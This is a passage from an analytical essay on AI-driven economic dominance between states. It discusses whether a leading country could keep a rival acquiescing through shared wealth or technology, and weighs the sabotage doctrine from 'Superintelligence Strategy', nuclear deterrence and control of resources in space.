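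The table also shows that the share a rival needs depends heavily on how it values wealth. In the two-period example, a rival that valued every unit of wealth equally needed about 40 per cent of tomorrow's output. A leader with 60 per cent of the total can't pay that and keep widening its lead, even if the rival consumes everything it receives. A rival that valued every doubling equally needed only 0.4 per cent, which even a leader with just over half of the total could afford. An accepted offer is therefore most likely to leave the leader dominant when the rival will settle for a small share.

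All of this assumes that larger economies grow faster. If both countries grew at the same rate regardless of size, as economies have roughly done until now, any permanent gift would slowly erode the lead.

A gift of technology would close the gap sooner than a gift of money. Suppose the rival lacks the leader's AI and gets only half as much growth from each unit it reinvests, so that its 40 units bring growth of 2 per cent. Access to the leader's AI would raise this to 4 per cent. To get the same increase from cash, the rival would have to receive and reinvest two thirds of the leader's output. Sharing the technology might cost the leader's companies nothing, and selling it would earn them a profit, so it is an easy concession for a government to offer. But if the two countries also traded freely, they would grow together and the leader would stop pulling away.

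Cash payments to a rival would affect the leader's advantage most on Sytsma's accumulation-driven route, where the leader stays ahead by spending more on hardware. They would have little effect on the frontier-driven route, where the technology gap widens by itself. A leader on that route could pay for a long time without losing ground, but its rival would have good reason to ask for technology instead.

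### Would the rival go on acquiescing?

An agreement that holds when the leader has 60 per cent of the combined output may not hold when it has 90 per cent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let its share fall that far. They predict that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner a monopoly on power or to escape control. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

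A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then have hackers or insiders covertly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants of the data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender has no good way to prevent these attacks. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Sabotage can also be mistaken for an ordinary fault, because training runs often go wrong anyway.

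*Superintelligence Strategy* criticises proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence because their supporters expect China to "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". This objection is strong against a leader that offers nothing, and the rival in the paper's analysis has received no share. The paper ends with a version of the offer, in which states grow rich together during the standoff and then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with "negotiated benefit-sharing". But under this plan no state pulls ahead before the sharing begins, so there would be no large lead for an offer to protect.

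The threat of sabotage could also help an offer succeed, because a rival might carry it out if the leader missed a payment. Stopping the payments would be risky for the leader as long as its most valuable AI runs at a few large, exposed sites.

This leverage would probably fade as the leader grew. Once the leader had thousands of data centres, a single attack would do less damage, and an attack on all of them would be close to war. The leader's AI might also become much better at keeping hackers out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. An AI leader could do the same to reassure its rival, but it would then have to leave its whole economy exposed to attack, not just a research project.

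It's also unclear when a rival would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that merely serve consumers and to act against destabilising projects, but a lead that grew through ordinary business might never include such a project. Over the 14.5 years of Sytsma's accumulation-driven route, each year's loss could look too small to justify an attack, and the rival could gradually end up in a position it would have fought to avoid had it happened all at once.

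The payments would give the rival a growing reason to keep the peace. Suppose the leader's output of 100 grows by 20 per cent a year and the rival's output of 67 grows by 4 per cent. If the leader pays 5 per cent of its output, the payment is worth 7.5 per cent of the rival's own output at the start and 31 per cent after ten years. After twenty years it is larger than everything the rival produces. The rival's government would then be very reluctant to attack, but it could also do little if the leader paid late or added new conditions.

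#### Nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, raised a different objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either country, largely because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy sees no reason for further growth to change that while deterrence holds, and Davidson accepted that he had overlooked the point.

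An economic lead would then be decisive only if it also produced the means to disarm a nuclear power. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large enough lead in AI might do this by undermining the certainty of retaliation, which has discouraged either side from striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible ways, such as finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building defences that stop any missiles that survive a first strike. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, agreed in an interview with Rodriguez that a state with such an ability could have unrivalled power to coerce others, but they consider it an open question whether AI will provide it.

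A rival with a secure deterrent could therefore keep acquiescing despite an enormous economic gap, then stop because the leader made one military discovery, such as a way to find the rival's submarines. A leader that wanted the acquiescence to last would have to share its wealth and also avoid certain lines of research, or let inspectors confirm that it had avoided them.

### Decisive over what?

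A leader that is bound to share its wealth falls short of the complete domination in Bostrom's definition, because it can't withhold its rival's share. The more firmly it is bound, the less complete its domination is. If it could stop paying without consequences, its advantage might be decisive, but the rival would then depend on the leader's goodwill and would have had good reason to refuse the offer.

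The leader might still control nearly all production. Suppose it produced 99 per cent of the two countries' output and gave a tenth of its own output to the rival, which consumed it. The rival would have about 11 per cent of the income but make only 1 per cent of the goods. Its people could be extremely rich by present standards, but its government would have almost no say in what the leader built next, what the leader's AI systems would do, or who could buy them.

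Resources in space could make this position permanent. Davidson points out that a country that captured most of the sun's energy would dominate economically. Even if it could take only a share equal to its share of world output, doing so while it produced 90 per cent of that output would turn a lead that others might eventually have closed into a permanent one. He also suggests that other countries might allow this if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. An accepted offer could contain such a promise, so the rival might give up the solar system's resources in return for safety at home.

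A careful rival would therefore ask for a fraction of the resources in space, fixed before anyone can reach them. A tenth of the sun's energy is more than a hundred million times what the Earth receives, which would be enough for any government that wanted its people to be rich, but not for one that minded the leader having nine times as much.

Other countries would have no part in the bargain unless the leader chose to include them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear dominance" in which a state could use weapons such as cyberweapons or drone swarms to subdue its adversaries without upsetting the nuclear balance. A leader could respect its rival's deterrent, pay the promised share in full, and still hold this power over most of the world. The rival might not object, especially if its payments grew with the leader's income.
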